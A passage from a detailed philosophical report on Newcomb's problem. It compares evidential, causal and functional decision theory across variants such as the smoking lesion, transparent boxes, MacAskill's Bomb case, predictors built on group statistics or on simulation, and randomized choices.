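Ahmed rejects this inference. Before the test, your choice is evidence about what is in the box, and afterwards it isn't, so he thinks different acts can be rational at the two times. Assuming that only a change in your causal knowledge could matter would beg the question against EDT. His reply is consistent, but it again commits EDT to avoiding information. If the two variants are equally common and the accuracy is 0.8, taking the test and then both boxes is worth $501,000, while taking one box without the test is worth $800,000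 (own arithmetic). An EDT agent would therefore refuse the test even if it were free.

Neal's argument relies on the inference that Ahmed rejects, so it is unlikely to persuade a committed evidentialist. An evidentialist can also question the comparison between rich and poor. If many towns of equal size played the impersonal game, half with 80% one-boxers and half with 20%, two-boxers would be $1,000 richer than one-boxers within each town. But across all the towns, one-boxers would average $800,000 and two-boxers $201,000, because most one-boxers would live where the boxes are full (own example).

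In the personal problem, too, two-boxers are $1,000 richer than one-boxers whose boxes had the same contents, but much poorer on average than one-boxers overall. The first comparison is more natural in the impersonal version, because everyone in a town has boxes with the same contents, but this doesn't show that it is the right comparison.

Neither EDT nor CDT supports taking both boxes in the impersonal problem but only one when the predictor has studied the chooser in particular. EDT recommends one box in both problems because the probabilities are the same, and CDT recommends two in both because the choice does not affect the contents. Someone who would choose differently in the two problems therefore needs a theory on which it matters that the prediction was about her.

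## The functional view: a prediction counts when it models the agent

FDT is a theory of that kind because its followers treat a prediction as varying with their decision only if the predictor made it by modelling how they decide.

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the idea with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. If you see 7336 on one display, you can be fairly sure that the other will show it too, although neither calculator affects the other. They agree because both compute the same function, and in FDT's terms the behaviour of each "subjunctively depends" on that function. They may also share a common cause, since people on Earth designed both, but we would expect 7336 even from a calculator built by aliens who had worked out arithmetic for themselves. A coincidental match does not show this kind of dependence. If calculators in Paris and Tokyo both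 happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

The link is strongest between an agent and an exact psychological twin. Suppose the two play a Prisoner's Dilemma in separate rooms for the sums in Newcomb's problem. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $1,001,000 and her twin gets nothing. CDT agents both defect, because neither can affect what the other does, and get $1,000 each. An FDT agent cooperates, because she reasons that her decision procedure will produce the same choice in both rooms. Levinstein and Soares say that she controls her twin's algorithm because it is the same as her own. In their view, EDT bases decisions on spurious correlations, while CDT dismisses correlations that are relevant to the decision.

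A predictor with an imperfect model of the agent is less closely linked to her than a twin would be. The agent imagines changing the output of her decision procedure but keeps the probability of an accurate prediction fixed at R. FDT therefore has the same accuracy threshold for one-boxing as EDT in the standard problem, and it recommends one-boxing even when the model is right 60% of the time (own derivation).

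Once an FDT agent has settled on one box, she is 99% sure that the million is in it. She still leaves the other box, because if her procedure returned "both boxes", the predictor would probably have left the opaque box empty. She reasons this way without believing that her choice sends a signal into the past. She thinks that changing her decision while holding an accurate prediction fixed is like imagining a calculator that shows 3159 for a sum that still comes to 7336.

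Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), denies that causalists imagine anything so odd. When they consider taking one box, they can suppose that the agent's decision function returns "one box", but they don't suppose that the predictor foresaw it.

### A predictor and a lesion

The smoking lesion problem has the same 99% correlation as Newcomb's problem, but nothing in it models the agent. In an imaginary world where smoking is harmless, a lesion makes people love smoking and, 99% of the time, gives them fatal lung cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000. She can't find out whether she has the lesion.

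Gibbard and Harper pointed out how closely the smoking problem matches Newcomb's problem. Smoking corresponds to two-boxing, and dying of cancer corresponds to an empty box. EDT and CDT reason as they do about the boxes, so EDT recommends refraining and CDT recommends smoking. Gibbard and Harper argued that a rational agent must treat the two problems alike, either taking one box and refraining or taking both boxes and smoking.

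FDT recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the smoking lesion problem. According to Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, this is because the output of an agent's procedure helps to explain both her act and an accurate prediction of it, but does not explain a lesion she has had from birth.

The lesion gives the agent her taste for smoking, so if she doesn't know whether she has the lesion, she doesn't know her own tastes either. Let L be the probability that she has it. She supposes that the procedure of someone who loves smoking returns "smoke" instead of "refrain". This changes neither L nor her risk of cancer. The output affects what she does only if she loves smoking, so smoking is better by L × $1,000.

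A CDT agent would also distinguish the two problems if someone offered her contracts in advance. She would pay to bind herself to one-boxing before the prediction but would turn down a contract not to smoke, because it would not make her healthier. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the problems differ in a way that matters to the decision. A causalist can agree but still say that the difference stops mattering once the predictor has filled the boxes.

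Even so, Yudkowsky and Soares call the lesion problem "badly confused" and say they include it only for its historical significance. Ellery Eells objected in 1984 that it asks people to choose without knowing their own desires. The problem is also unfair to EDT. If the agent lives among people who follow EDT, none of them smoke, so smoking can't be correlated with the lesion and the probabilities she relies on are false. They would be accurate only if her neighbours decided differently and she didn't know it. Since EDT can also use the tickle defence here, Yudkowsky and Soares recommend that philosophers abandon the example.

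They offer other cases against EDT, including one without hidden desires. An agent may take $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, and she then needs a $1,000 check-up. If an EDT agent believes she almost always takes $1, taking $100 would suggest a ray had hit her, and she would expect to lose $900 overall. She therefore takes $1, while CDT and FDT agents take $100. But the example depends on her odd initial belief. An EDT agent who expects to take $100 will take it, because taking $1 would then suggest a ray had hit her (own derivation).

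### When the agent can see the money

In Gary Drescher's variant of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in one box only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 in the other on seeing both full. If she does see both full, CDT recommends taking both, for $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. EDT does too, because her choice is no longer evidence about contents she can already see. The predictor's accuracy therefore makes no difference under either theory.

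Accuracy still matters under FDT. When an FDT agent sees the money, she does not recalculate everything on the assumption that it is there. She uses what she sees to identify the output she is choosing, which is what her procedure returns when it meets a full box. She then counts all the consequences of that output, including its effect on whether she would have met a full box at all. Let *q* be the probability that she takes both boxes if she finds the second one empty. At an accuracy of 0.99, her two options are worth:

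One-boxing on a full box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × q × $1,000 = $990,000 + $10q

Two-boxing on a full box: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × q × $1,000 = $10,010 + $990q

If she would certainly take both on finding the second box empty, as she should, *q* is 1 and the totals are $990,010 and $11,000. She leaves the visible $1,000 behind. (Yudkowsky and Soares misprint the $10,010 as "$110,00", which doesn't affect their conclusion.)

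When *q* is 1, FDT recommends one-boxing whenever R is above M/(2M − K), or about 0.50025. This is slightly below the threshold for the ordinary problem because a mispredicted one-boxer sees the empty box and can still collect $1,000 (own derivation).

Yudkowsky and Soares defend one-boxing, which looks to many people like throwing money away. They argue that CDT and EDT agents would both bind themselves to one-box if they knew about the problem in advance, and that if it is rational to bind yourself, it should also be rational to act predictably as though you had.

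They also compare the problem with one that Derek Parfit devised. A driver finds a traveller dying in the desert and will take her to the city only if she agrees to pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce the agreement but detects lies with 99% accuracy. Once the traveller is in the city, CDT and EDT both recommend keeping the money, so a traveller who follows either theory can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave her behind. If dying is as bad as losing $1,000,000, a traveller who would pay has an expected loss of $10,990, compared with $990,000 for one who wouldn't (own arithmetic).

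The traveller's problem has the same structure as the transparent boxes, with a rescue in place of the million. Yet some philosophers think the traveller should pay and that someone who sees two full boxes should take both. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that these different answers come from the framing, perhaps because refusing to pay means betraying someone who saved your life.

A causalist can explain the moral feeling differently. Schwarz points out that CDT agents who care about other people, or have a strong sense of pride, will often do what FDT recommends because of what they want. A traveller who cares about keeping her word would pay under CDT. But nobody has a similar reason to leave $1,000 in a transparent box, and Schwarz's well-meaning CDT agent would still take both boxes.

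### A visible bomb

Giving up $1,000 after winning a million is a small sacrifice, but *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) describes a case in which the agent who follows FDT dies. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will slowly burn you to death if you take that box. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor ran a simulation of you, planning to put a bomb in Left if the simulation took Right and to leave Left empty if it took Left. The predictor errs only once in a trillion trillion times. It left a note saying that it predicted you would take Right and so planted the bomb. You are the last person in the universe, so your choice can't influence any future predictor.

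CDT and EDT recommend paying the $100. FDT recommends taking Left, because if your procedure returned "Left" on seeing the bomb, it would also have returned "Left" in the simulation, and there would almost certainly have been no bomb.

Suppose burning to death is as bad for you as losing $10 million, and you would take Left for free if you saw no bomb there. Before the prediction, a policy of taking Left even when you see a bomb has an expected cost of $10 million divided by a trillion trillion, far less than a cent. A policy of paying whenever you see a bomb has an expected cost of almost exactly $100. FDT therefore favours Left unless burning is worse than losing about a hundred trillion trillion dollars (own arithmetic).

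FDT still favours taking Left when the predictor is far less accurate than that. With an error rate of one in a million, the policy of taking Left has an expected cost of $10. FDT's answer changes at about one error in 100,000. At one in 1,000, the expected cost is $10,000, so FDT recommends paying (own arithmetic). CDT and EDT recommend paying at any of these rates, because you can see the bomb.

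MacAskill thinks the case shows that FDT breaks a basic requirement he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: if you know exactly what situation you are in and what each act will bring, you should choose the act with the best result. Here FDT recommends an act that brings a horrible death over one that costs $100. He considers this much less plausible than the worst recommendation CDT or EDT gives.

One commenter on MacAskill's essay pointed out that it leaves out what the simulation saw. If the simulation saw an empty Left box, it would have taken Left, and only a rare error could have put a bomb there. The predictor would then never have modelled how you respond to a visible bomb, so functional reasoning would also favour paying. FDT recommends Left only if the simulation faced the bomb and the note as you do, in which case you might be the simulation. The commenter adds that a purely selfish person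 could then reason that her choice doesn't matter if she is the simulation, but that taking Left kills her if she is not, so she should pay.

Abram Demski, who defends FDT in the same discussion, accepts that the agent should take Left. He evaluates a decision by the problem's stated probabilities, before the agent observes anything. By that standard, people who would take Left do better in all but one in a trillion trillion cases. He compares complaining about the bomb to making an excellent bet and complaining when it loses. Another defender, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supported the work on FDT, compares the objection to calling people fools for boarding a plane that later crashed.

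These comparisons support adopting the policy in advance. They are less useful for deciding whether to carry it out, because the gambler and the passengers chose before they knew the result, whereas in Bomb you see the result and can still choose.

The second defender's other example avoids this difficulty. Someone offers you a bet on a fair coin that pays $2 if you win and costs $1 if you lose. You may refuse to pay after losing, but you collect your winnings only if the other party predicted that you would have paid if you had lost. With a perfect predictor, people who pay when they lose gain 50 cents per bet on average, and those who refuse gain nothing (own arithmetic). Someone who follows Guaranteed Payoffs will refuse to pay after losing, so the principle also rules out a profitable and fairly ordinary arrangement.

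MacAskill objects to evaluating choices by earlier probabilities. Suppose you used to think you preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but you have tasted both and prefer hummus. Your earlier probabilities favor ordering avocado, which would be silly. Demski answers that a policy can respond to what you learn. Even by the earlier probabilities, the best policy is to order whichever sandwich you turn out to like. This policy picks the same sandwich as your updated probabilities because nobody has predicted your order and set the menu accordingly. In Bomb, what you see depends on a prediction of how you would respond to it, so the best policy and the best act given what you see can differ.

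MacAskill can accept that it is better to be the kind of person who would take Left. He proposes judging dispositions and acts separately, each by its own consequences, so a good disposition can produce an irrational act. Yudkowsky and Soares want one standard for both. They doubt that a theory of rational choice can be right if it advises people to stop following it, as CDT does when it recommends committing in advance to one-boxing. Neither Bomb nor the coin bet settles this disagreement, though Bomb shows how much an agent may have to give up under FDT's single standard.

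Another commenter thinks the example exploits people's difficulty with tiny chances of terrible outcomes, and suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. FDT would then recommend Left if the predictor were right more than about 91% of the time (this report's calculation). That recommendation is less shocking, but you would still pay $1,000 when you could have paid $100, so MacAskill's principle still applies.

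### Supposing the impossible

Schwarz calls FDT's advice "insane" in several cases, including the transparent boxes and blackmail, where FDT recommends refusing to pay. He concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. He also objects that FDT does not explain how to calculate the probabilities it needs. Those probabilities come from a graph of what depends on the agent's procedure, and Yudkowsky and Soares admit that it is "not yet clear how to construct such a thing". They call this perhaps the largest open problem for the theory.

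The problem arises because the output of a function is a mathematical fact. If FDT returns "one box" for Newcomb's problem, then supposing that it returns "both boxes" is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Philosophers call a conditional that begins with such a supposition a counterpossible. Mathematicians also make impossible suppositions in proofs by contradiction, but they accept every conclusion that follows, and a contradiction implies everything. By that standard, Schwarz says, it would be true that if FDT recommended two-boxing, the opaque box would be empty, and equally true that it would contain a million dollars, or a round square.

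He also doubts that the resulting numbers would satisfy the laws of probability, because an agent who remains certain of the axioms of arithmetic is certain of things that rule out the supposition. It is also unclear how much else should change under the supposition. If FDT returned a different answer in this problem, it might also do so in others. An agent who let those answers vary too could choose an act in this problem for the benefits of a different act in another.

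Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians comfortably reason about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. An FDT agent needs only a way to judge how predictions of her would change, not a general account of impossible suppositions. Demski adds that CDT also needs someone to supply a graph, in its case a causal one. But Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that Judea Pearl has explained how to work out causal structure from observation and experiment, and that nobody has done the same for the wider kind of dependence FDT uses.

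Impossible suppositions may be avoidable in most cases. Schwarz asks why the agent shouldn't suppose instead that she is the kind of person who chooses a certain act, which is at least possible. Kocurek, a causal decision theorist, develops a similar idea, on which "my decision procedure" can refer to whichever procedure the agent would be using, and she might have used a different one. On this reading, FDT still recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the lesion problem. Kocurek thinks the impossible suppositions are needed only when an agent is certain which function she runs. Few people are, although a computer program with access to its own source code might be. He thinks this remaining problem can be solved, but considers the best solution an open question.

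Schwarz's suggestion would also change which people the supposition covers. As Yudkowsky and Soares present FDT, the agent supposes a different output wherever anyone runs the procedure. Schwarz imagines a man deciding whether to have a child, who knows that having one would make his life miserable. The man has reason to believe that his father followed FDT in exactly the same situation. If FDT recommended having no children, he might well not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. FDT therefore recommends having the child, and he ends up with a much worse life than a CDT agent in his position. One reader replied that the story needs an endless line of ancestors who all followed FDT for the same reason. Schwarz answered that he meant the link between father and son to be only probable.

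It can also be hard to say whether a predictor and an agent are running the same procedure. Levinstein and Soares acknowledge that a full version of FDT needs an account of when two algorithms are similar. MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about this. He extends the calculator example to a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. If the sign marks negative numbers there too, the calculator is computing the negative of each of our answers. If it marks positive numbers there, the calculator is computing the same sums as ours. MacAskill concludes that whether a predictor ran your algorithm depends on how we choose to interpret its output. One commenter replied that the two calculators correspond step by step under either interpretation, and that FDT needs only this correspondence. The reply works for a simulation that responds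 to each situation as the agent would, but not for a predictor that never simulates her. MacAskill thinks most ways of predicting people don't involve simulating them.

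## Does it matter how the predictor gets its accuracy?

Two equally accurate predictors can work differently. One may know only how people of a certain age and education usually choose, while the other simulates the participant's thoughts. An EDT agent can ignore the difference as long as R still applies to her. An FDT agent has to ask whether the prediction comes from a model of how she decides. Neal thinks the method can change CDT's answer too, and he analyzes both kinds of predictor in detail.

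### Prediction from statistics about groups

Groups of people differ on average in almost everything, so they probably differ in how often they take one box. A broad group such as philosophy students will usually include many one-boxers and many two-boxers, so the predictor does better by combining traits. Four yes-or-no traits, such as whether someone was born in North America or has taken a philosophy course, give 16 categories. The traits don't have to influence the choice; height, for example, may help only because it correlates with the participant's sex.

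In one of Neal's examples, 80% of people belong to group A, where 5% take one box, and 20% belong to group B, where 55% do. One-boxers from A make up 4% of the population, and one-boxers from B make up 11%. If the predictor assumes that everyone will do what most of their group does, its accuracy is 11/15 (0.733) for one-boxers and 76/85 (0.894) for two-boxers.

To make the two accuracies equal, the predictor has to randomize. It still predicts one-boxing for everyone in B, but also predicts it for a random 13.9% of A. Both accuracies are then 0.770, the highest equal value these groups allow. Equal accuracy can even require predicting one-boxing for most of a group whose members mostly take both boxes. Suppose all the one-boxers belong to a tenth of the population, and 40% of that tenth take one box. The best equal accuracy is then 0.941, and to reach it the predictor has to predict one-boxing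 for 94.1% of that tenth.

To learn how often each group takes one box, the predictor has to deceive its first participants, as in Neal's impersonal problem, and it needs many of them. Twenty yes-or-no traits give over a million categories, and counting choices in each would take hundreds of millions of people. A statistical model with only pairwise interactions would need 231 parameters (own arithmetic from Neal's formula). The predictor could use this model to sort people into a few groups and then check each group's choices with a new sample.

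Shafir and Tversky's experiment gives a rough idea of how accurately people's choices can be predicted. They later found a simple rule, based on participants' earlier answers, that would have identified 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Neal thinks these figures are probably too high, because the researchers chose the rule to fit the same 40 people.

### What the participant can work out

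Whether R applies to a participant depends on how much she knows about the method. In *The philosopher's paradox*, Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019) imagine a game show where an oracle called Cassandra interviews the contestants and predicts their choices with 99% accuracy. The first contestant, a single parent, takes one box and wins the million. The second is a graduate student in philosophy, and Cassandra asked her only about that. Her classmates have just scoffed at the first contestant for leaving $1,000 behind. She takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty.

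Viger and colleagues favour one-boxing, but Neal thinks the student was right to take both boxes. The student knows that Cassandra based the prediction only on her field of study, and that philosophy students nearly always take both boxes. She can therefore infer, before choosing, that the opaque box is empty, and EDT also recommends taking both.

Neal repairs the story by making the student a former intelligence officer who has just begun studying philosophy and doesn't know what her classmates think. Her choice is then evidence of what philosophy students usually do, and so of what Cassandra predicted. But if she thinks her unusual past makes her different from other students, the 99% figure again doesn't apply to her.

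The two groups in Neal's example work in the same way. If a participant knows that she belongs to A and that the predictor forecasts one-boxing for 13.9% of its members, the opaque box is full with probability 0.139 whichever act she chooses, so EDT recommends taking both boxes. If she doesn't know her group, R still applies to her even if she knows all the other figures. She could plausibly not know her group if it depends on something like brain volume or a gene. If she then takes one box, there is a 73.3% chance that she belongs to B, where the box is always full, and a 26.7% chance that she belongs to A, where it is full 13.9% of the time. Her probability of finding the million is therefore 0.770 (own arithmetic).

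She may instead know her group but not how often its members take one box. Neal calculates what she should then believe if there are two groups and the overall accuracy is 0.7. In the first three rows below, she starts out thinking that any rate of one-boxing is equally likely in each group. In the last row, she expects rates of about 28% in the larger group and 40% in the smaller one before she takes the predictor's accuracy into account. I calculated the last column myself.

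| Her group | Prediction right if she takes one box | Prediction right if she takes both | EDT's margin for one box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the population | 0.700 | 0.700 | $399,000 |
| The larger group (80%) | 0.717 | 0.717 | $433,000 |
| The smaller group (20%) | 0.631 | 0.631 | $261,000 |
| The smaller group, with different initial beliefs | 0.769 | 0.287 | $55,000 |

The predictor can have an accuracy of 0.7 overall but be less accurate for a small group, so members of that group should trust it less. The case in the last row breaks Neal's condition that R should apply to the participant whichever act she chooses, but EDT still recommends taking one box.

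A participant's private knowledge about herself has a similar effect. She may have developed a headache while deliberating, or thought of an argument for two-boxing that seems unusually clever to her. In Neal's example with two equal groups, if a private trait like this divides people 80 to 20, someone in the minority should put the predictor's accuracy at 0.562 instead of 0.7. The predictor can reduce the problem by keeping its categories secret, because the participant then can't tell whether her unusual traits are common in her own category.

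Viger and colleagues think that a player doesn't need to know the predictor's method, as long as its success isn't luck. They would take both boxes if its past successes were lucky guesses. If the successes weren't luck, some causal process must lead from the player's state of mind at the interview to her final choice. They treat the interview and the choice as parts of a single act, like a golf swing. A golfer who plans to leave out the follow-through will hit the ball badly, even though the follow-through comes after the ball has left the club.

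The comparison gives the player a good reason to be disposed to one-box before the interview. It is less helpful to someone who first thinks hard about the problem after the boxes are full, and Neal objects that people can reconsider and reach a quite different conclusion. The golfer's plan spoils her shot because it affects how she strikes the ball, but a change of mind after the interview can't affect Cassandra. Cassandra may have foreseen the change, but then the player's earlier state caused both the prediction and the choice, and CDT disregards correlations that come from a common cause.

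### Prediction by simulation

Predictions based on group statistics will always be wrong about some people. A participant's choice might depend on whether she recalls a particular memory, or on whether her pencil breaks mid-calculation. Neal therefore thinks that an accuracy such as 0.9999 requires a detailed simulation of her thoughts and surroundings. Adding more detail about her brain to the categories wouldn't be enough, because nobody in the predictor's records would match her.

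Aaronson (2013) similarly argues in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* that you could base your choice on anything, even whether a childhood friend's name has an even number of letters. He calls the prediction problem "you-complete" because solving it reliably would require a simulation detailed enough to count as another copy of you.

Statistics could in principle achieve the same accuracy. Suppose two people in every ten thousand carry a rare gene, one of those two takes one box, and everyone without the gene takes both boxes. A predictor that tests for the gene and predicts one-boxing for 99.99% of carriers is right about 99.99% of one-boxers and 99.99% of two-boxers (own example). Real people are much harder to sort, so Neal's claim is plausible in practice. But a CDT agent who didn't know whether she carried the gene would still take both boxes.

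Simulation can change CDT's answer if the simulated participant is conscious. Neal assumes functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works, whatever it is made of. A sufficiently detailed simulation would then have experiences just like the real participant's, and someone deliberating about the boxes couldn't tell which of the two she was. If she is real, taking one box costs her $1,000. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real participant's box. With a probability of one half for each, CDT's margin for one-boxing is:

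0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

R does not appear in this calculation, but EDT's margin is $999,000 × R, because one-boxing is also evidence that the other version of her one-boxes. The two margins are equal when R is 0.5 and her choice gives no such evidence (own arithmetic).

*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) gives the same argument as a possible way to make CDT agree with the policy that is best before the prediction. The idea that the predictor might use a simulation goes back at least to 1979, when David Lewis suggested that it might make a replica of him and see what the replica did. Neal finds it strange that this suggestion has appeared several times without anyone noticing that the person deciding might be the replica.

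If the simulation isn't conscious, the argument fails. The participant knows she is conscious, so she knows she is real, and CDT again recommends taking both boxes. But she doesn't have to be sure that functionalism is true, because CDT recommends taking only one box if the probability that she is the simulation is above K/(M + K), or one in 1,001. If functionalism would make her equally likely to be the real participant or the simulation, she only has to give it a probability of about 0.2% (own derivation).

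The argument also assumes that the simulated participant cares about the real one. The simulation will probably end soon after she chooses, before she can receive any money. If she cared only about herself, her choice would matter to her only if she were real, and CDT would recommend both boxes. Neal thinks it would be bizarre not to care about someone almost identical to her, especially when she might be that person. Very little concern is enough. If she is equally likely to be real or simulated, she should take one box as long as she values a dollar for the real participant more than a tenth of a cent for herself (own arithmetic).

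Neal concludes that the appeal of one-boxing at very high accuracy is no reason to prefer EDT, because CDT recommends it too. (If the predictor uses several unreliable simulations, randomizing may be slightly better than one-boxing.) An evidentialist can reply that one-boxing seemed attractive before anyone suggested that the participant might be a simulation. Neal's argument shows that CDT can recommend one-boxing, but perhaps not for the reason people originally had.

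### Between a trait and a model

FDT's answer also depends on how the predictor makes its prediction. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill describes a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. A second predictor paints the transparent box green, your favourite colour, knowing that you will struggle to leave it behind. Neither predictor runs or represents your decision procedure, so MacAskill thinks FDT would treat their accuracy as only a correlation and recommend taking both boxes. He objects that the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked.

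*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* treats the link between agent and predictor as part of the problem, and one-boxing follows from that assumption. The argument is consistent, but it doesn't cover predictors for which the assumption is false. Abram Demski suggested to MacAskill that FDT could recommend two-boxing against them. MacAskill replied that FDT would then lose much of its original motivation.

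A functional theorist might also doubt that group statistics are merely correlated with the participant's choice. In Neal's scheme, the statistics come from people who faced the same choice. If some of them reasoned exactly as she does, then supposing that her procedure had a different output means supposing that they chose differently too, which would change the statistics.

MacAskill also objects that there is no sharp line between a statistical regularity and a prediction. Suppose a physical process, like the lesion in the smoking problem, makes people likely to take one box and also puts money in their opaque boxes. FDT recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose that another agent observes the process, works out who will take one box, and puts in the money. FDT's defenders would presumably now recommend taking only one. But this agent might barely understand what it is doing, or the process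 might gradually become more complicated until it resembled a predictor. At some point a tiny physical change would reverse FDT's recommendation, which MacAskill finds very implausible.

One reply is that dependence comes in degrees. Let *d* be the increase in the probability of a full box when the agent supposes that her procedure returns "one box" instead of "both boxes". FDT's margin for one-boxing is then:

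d × M − K

*d* is 0 for a trait that doesn't depend on her procedure at all, and 2R − 1 for a model with accuracy R. If *d* jumped from 0 to 0.8, its value for a model with an accuracy of 0.9, the margin would jump from −$1,000 to $799,000. If *d* rises gradually, so does the margin, and the recommendation changes at *d* = 0.001, where the two acts are equally good (own derivation). EDT's recommendation also changes at a threshold, R = 0.5005, and CDT's can change when a small shift in probability makes one causal structure more likely than another.

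This answers the objection only if *d* can take values in between. Levinstein and Soares's account covers exact copies but doesn't give a number for partial resemblance. The low threshold is also a problem, because with the standard sums FDT would recommend taking one box even against the predictor who knows only your nationality, unless *d* in that case were below one in a thousand.

### Could such a predictor exist?

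Some philosophers doubt that any real predictor could fit the story. Ahmed calls the problem science fiction even at an accuracy of 90%. In 1977, Mackie claimed that no conceivable situation satisfies everything the paradox seems to require, including a highly accurate predictor. In 2018, Bermúdez was not sure that Mackie had considered every possibility, but he saw little point in inventing more elaborate predictors. He challenged those who think the problem forces us to rethink evidential decision theory to describe a case in full and explain how a rational person could arrive at the probabilities it requires.

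Neal's scheme meets much of this challenge at moderate accuracy. He explains where the predictor's figures come from and why a participant who knows little about the groups should think that R applies to her. But he can't guarantee that the predictor will find a suitable R. If people hear that the accuracy is 0.7, their choices might reduce it to 0.65, and if they hear 0.65, their choices might reduce it to 0.6. In the worst case, no figure above 0.5 would remain true once participants knew it. Neal thinks this is unlikely, because he sees little reason for people to become less predictable when they hear that the predictor is less accurate. He doesn't expect anyone to run the scheme, and his argument only requires that we can easily imagine it.

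Neal partly agrees with the sceptics about very accurate predictors. Quantum physics rules out an exact copy of a person's physical state, and nobody knows whether a rougher copy would make the same choices often enough. A simulation also leaves the participant unsure whether the predictor has already filled the real boxes. Neal accepts that this could violate the problem's conditions, in which case he would say the highly accurate version is impossible. A program on an ordinary digital computer would be easy to copy and predict perfectly, but he sets this aside because the standard problem is about human choices.

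Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, thinks it is a mistake to look for a mechanism. Following Richard Jeffrey, who eventually compared Newcomb problems to Escher's impossible staircase, he concludes that there is no right choice. If the predictor scans the participant's brain and relies on a state that comes before her decision, she could still decide differently. The brain state that constitutes the decision comes too late to cause the prediction. Slezak also describes the problem as a disguised game against oneself, in which the participant, as part of deliberating, predicts the result of her own deliberation.

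A fallible predictor is possible despite the gap between the scan and the decision. Slezak's own predictor is right 95% of the time, so it only needs an earlier brain state that makes one choice very likely. Weather forecasters predict tomorrow's rain from today's atmosphere in the same way. The circularity would be a problem for a participant who tried to work out the prediction before choosing. Neither EDT nor CDT requires her to do this, because EDT needs only the predictor's accuracy and CDT compares the two acts under each possible prediction.

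### What would settle the dispute

Building Neal's category predictor would show whether real people can face Newcomb's problem. It would not show what they should do, because evidentialists and causalists could agree on every result and still disagree about which act was rational. Cases in which the theories disagree because of the method are more useful (own comparison):

| How the predictor works | EDT | CDT | FDT |
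|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics about groups, R = 0.8 | one box | both boxes | both boxes, on MacAskill's reading |
| An unconscious model of the agent's reasoning, R = 0.9 | one box | both boxes | one box |
| A conscious simulation, R = 0.9999 | one box | one box, if she cares about the real participant | one box |

Someone confident about taking both boxes in the first case has a reason to reject EDT, and someone confident about taking one box in the second has a reason to reject CDT. None of the earlier experiments compared different prediction methods at the same accuracy, so they don't show how many people hold either view. Even if they did, a causalist could say the one-boxers were mistaken.

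Neal would treat an unconscious simulation like prediction from categories, but he says he will not argue for this. His case for two-boxing relies on examples that use group statistics, so he needs such an argument to extend that case to a model of one person's reasoning. FDT's defenders still lack the theory of impossible suppositions they need to calculate *d*. Until they have one, they can't show that FDT should recommend different acts in the first two cases.

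## What a random choice can do against a predictor

If a person lets an unpredictable device choose for her, a predictor can foresee at most *q*, the probability that she will take one box. The usual statement of Newcomb's problem does not specify what the predictor then does with the opaque box, and she can gain by randomizing only under some of the possible rules.

Under Nozick's rule, the predictor leaves the box empty for anyone who randomizes. Under Aaronson's rule, which Neal reports, the predictor puts in the million with probability *q*. Neal also mentions that a forecast of one-boxing could count as correct whenever *q* is at least one half. He doesn't make this a rule for filling the box, but a predictor could use it as one. The table gives the expected payoffs if the predictor knows *q* exactly (own arithmetic).

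| What the predictor does | q = 1 | q = 1/2 | q = 0 | Best q before the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the box empty for randomizers (Nozick) | $1,000,000 | $500 | $1,000 | 1 |
| Fills the box with probability q (Aaronson) | $1,000,000 | $500,500 | $1,000 | 1 |
| Fills the box if q is at least 1/2 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,500 | $1,000 | 1/2 |

Under Nozick's rule, randomizing is worse than either definite choice, because a randomizer finds the opaque box empty and sometimes leaves the visible $1,000 behind. Under Aaronson's rule, the expected payoff is $1,000 + $999,000 × *q*, where *q* is the probability of taking one box. Neal notes that EDT then recommends a *q* of 1 and CDT a *q* of 0, so the two theories still conflict even though the predictor may be right only half the time. A predictor that could foresee every toss would give randomizers the same average payoff, because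 they would get $1,000,000 whenever the toss had them take one box and $1,000 whenever it had them take both (own derivation).

Randomizing pays only under the threshold rule. A person whose *q* is one half always finds the million and takes the second box half the time, which adds $500 on average. If the predictor might mistakenly put her *q* slightly below one half, she should choose a higher *q*. Moving from 0.5 to 0.6 costs her $100 on average, so it is worthwhile if it raises the probability of a full box by more than one in ten thousand (own arithmetic).

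Once the predictor has filled the boxes, CDT recommends a *q* of 0 under all three rules. A CDT agent who tossed a coin would take both boxes however it landed, and a predictor who understood this would treat her as an ordinary two-boxer. Under the threshold rule, she would pay up to $999,500 beforehand for a device that forced her to act on the result of a fair coin toss. An EDT agent doesn't need such a device, because if the toss came up for one box, taking both would be evidence that the predictor had foreseen that she would ignore the result and had left the opaque box empty (own derivation).

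### Several imperfect simulations

Neal describes a more natural case in which randomizing helps. A predictor that can't simulate a participant perfectly might run three simulations and go by the majority. Suppose the real participant and each simulated one independently take one box with probability *q*. At least two of the three simulations then take one box with probability 3q²(1 − q) + q³, and the real participant's expected payoff is:

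$1,000,000 × (3q² − 2q³) + $1,000 × (1 − q)

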